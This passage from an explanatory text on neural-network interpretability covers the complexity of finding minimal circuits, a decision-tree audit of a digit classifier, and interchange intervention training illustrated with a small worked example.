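| Question | Difficulty in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Can a circuit of at most *k* neurons reproduce the output on one given input? | NP-complete |
| Can such a circuit reproduce the output on every input? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
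| Does the output on one input survive the removal of any *k* neurons from a given set? | coNP-complete |
| How many circuits reproduce the output on one input? | #P-complete |
| Find a circuit for one input and one neuron it can't do without | Polynomial time |

Anyone can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. For a coNP-complete problem, a counterexample is quick to check, but proving that none exists may take an extremely long time. Finding a small circuit that works on every input is harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit requires searching all the inputs for a failure. Counting circuits is at least as hard as determining whether one exists. Finding a small circuit remains hard in shallow networks, and Adolfi and colleagues prove that several standard kinds of approximation don't make it easy either.

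A binary search easily answers the last question. The whole network gives the right output and an empty one doesn't, so if we remove the neurons in a fixed order, the output must change at some point. We can find such a point by testing halfway and repeating the process on a half in which the output must change, which takes about ten tests for 1,000 neurons. But the resulting circuit may contain many unnecessary neurons.

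These results rule out a fast method that works for every network if, as most computer scientists believe, NP-complete problems have no fast general solution. They don't show that the questions are hard for the networks people actually train. Programs for solving NP-complete problems often work well in practice, and Hadad and colleagues used one to find lower limits on circuit size. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier, but they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise, because existing search methods often give inconsistent or unfaithful circuits. Those failures could also reflect weaknesses in the methods.

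*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) proves that checking whether a decision system can do without one of its inputs is coNP-complete, even if the system has only two possible actions. A known structure can still make an exhaustive check feasible. Simas checks a digit classifier whose input is 16 image blocks, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks were enough to give the same predictions on 510 test images, but 15 were necessary across all 4.3 billion possible inputs.

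Simas didn't have to run all 4.3 billion inputs, because the classifier is a decision tree. Each branch ends in a prediction that applies to a whole set of inputs, so it was enough to compare these sets. The design of the digit networks also made them easier to audit, because in all but the bypass networks, the final block received only one bit about each digit. Language models don't have such a bottleneck.

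### Training a network to have the right structure

Developers can also train a network to match the high-level model from the start. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced *interchange intervention training* for this purpose in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*. As in distributed alignment search, the high-level model supplies the right answer after each swap, but the training adjusts the network's weights to produce that answer and keeps the places in the network assigned to the variables fixed.

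The smallest example is a network that outputs "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. It has two middle neurons. The first computes 0.45*x*₁ + 0.05*x*₂, the second computes 0.05*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂, and the network outputs "true" if their sum exceeds 1. It is right on all four input pairs. In the high-level model, each middle variable copies one input.

When the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 0), the high-level model predicts "true" after the first neuron is swapped. But the neurons now hold 0.45 and 0.5, which add up to only 0.95, too little for the network to output "true". The network had been relying on the small contribution each neuron receives from the other input. Six of the 32 possible swaps fail, so the IIA is 81.25 per cent. One training step on a failed swap raised the main weights to about 0.50 and 0.55 and slightly lowered the threshold, and all 32 swaps then succeeded.

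If the training error is zero for every pair of inputs, the high-level model is guaranteed to be a causal abstraction of the network. In larger networks, developers can train and test on only a sample of pairs, and the error rarely reaches zero, so they still have to measure the IIA after training. Geiger and colleagues tested the method on a vision task and two language tasks. The resulting networks fitted their high-level models better, and generalized better to new combinations of familiar elements, than networks trained with extra examples or extra tasks based on the same models.

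Interchange intervention training would also have penalised the bypass networks, because it requires the answer to change when the pointer's bit is changed. Their developers had trained the bit to encode the pointer's size, but nothing in that training required the final block to use the bit.

A successful match still doesn't show that the network has only the intended structure. Méloux and colleagues found many algorithms and alignments that fitted the same small networks perfectly. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) also treats a match as necessary but not sufficient. Sun and Toneva used a more recent technique to produce 600 transformers, each constrained to keep one of six known algorithms for checking whether a list contains every number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Such networks are useful for testing interpretability methods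 because researchers know in advance what the methods should find.

Even a training error of zero applies only to the inputs used. If developers swap only between images in which large digits are red and small digits are green, a network passes every swap whether its bits respond to color or shape.
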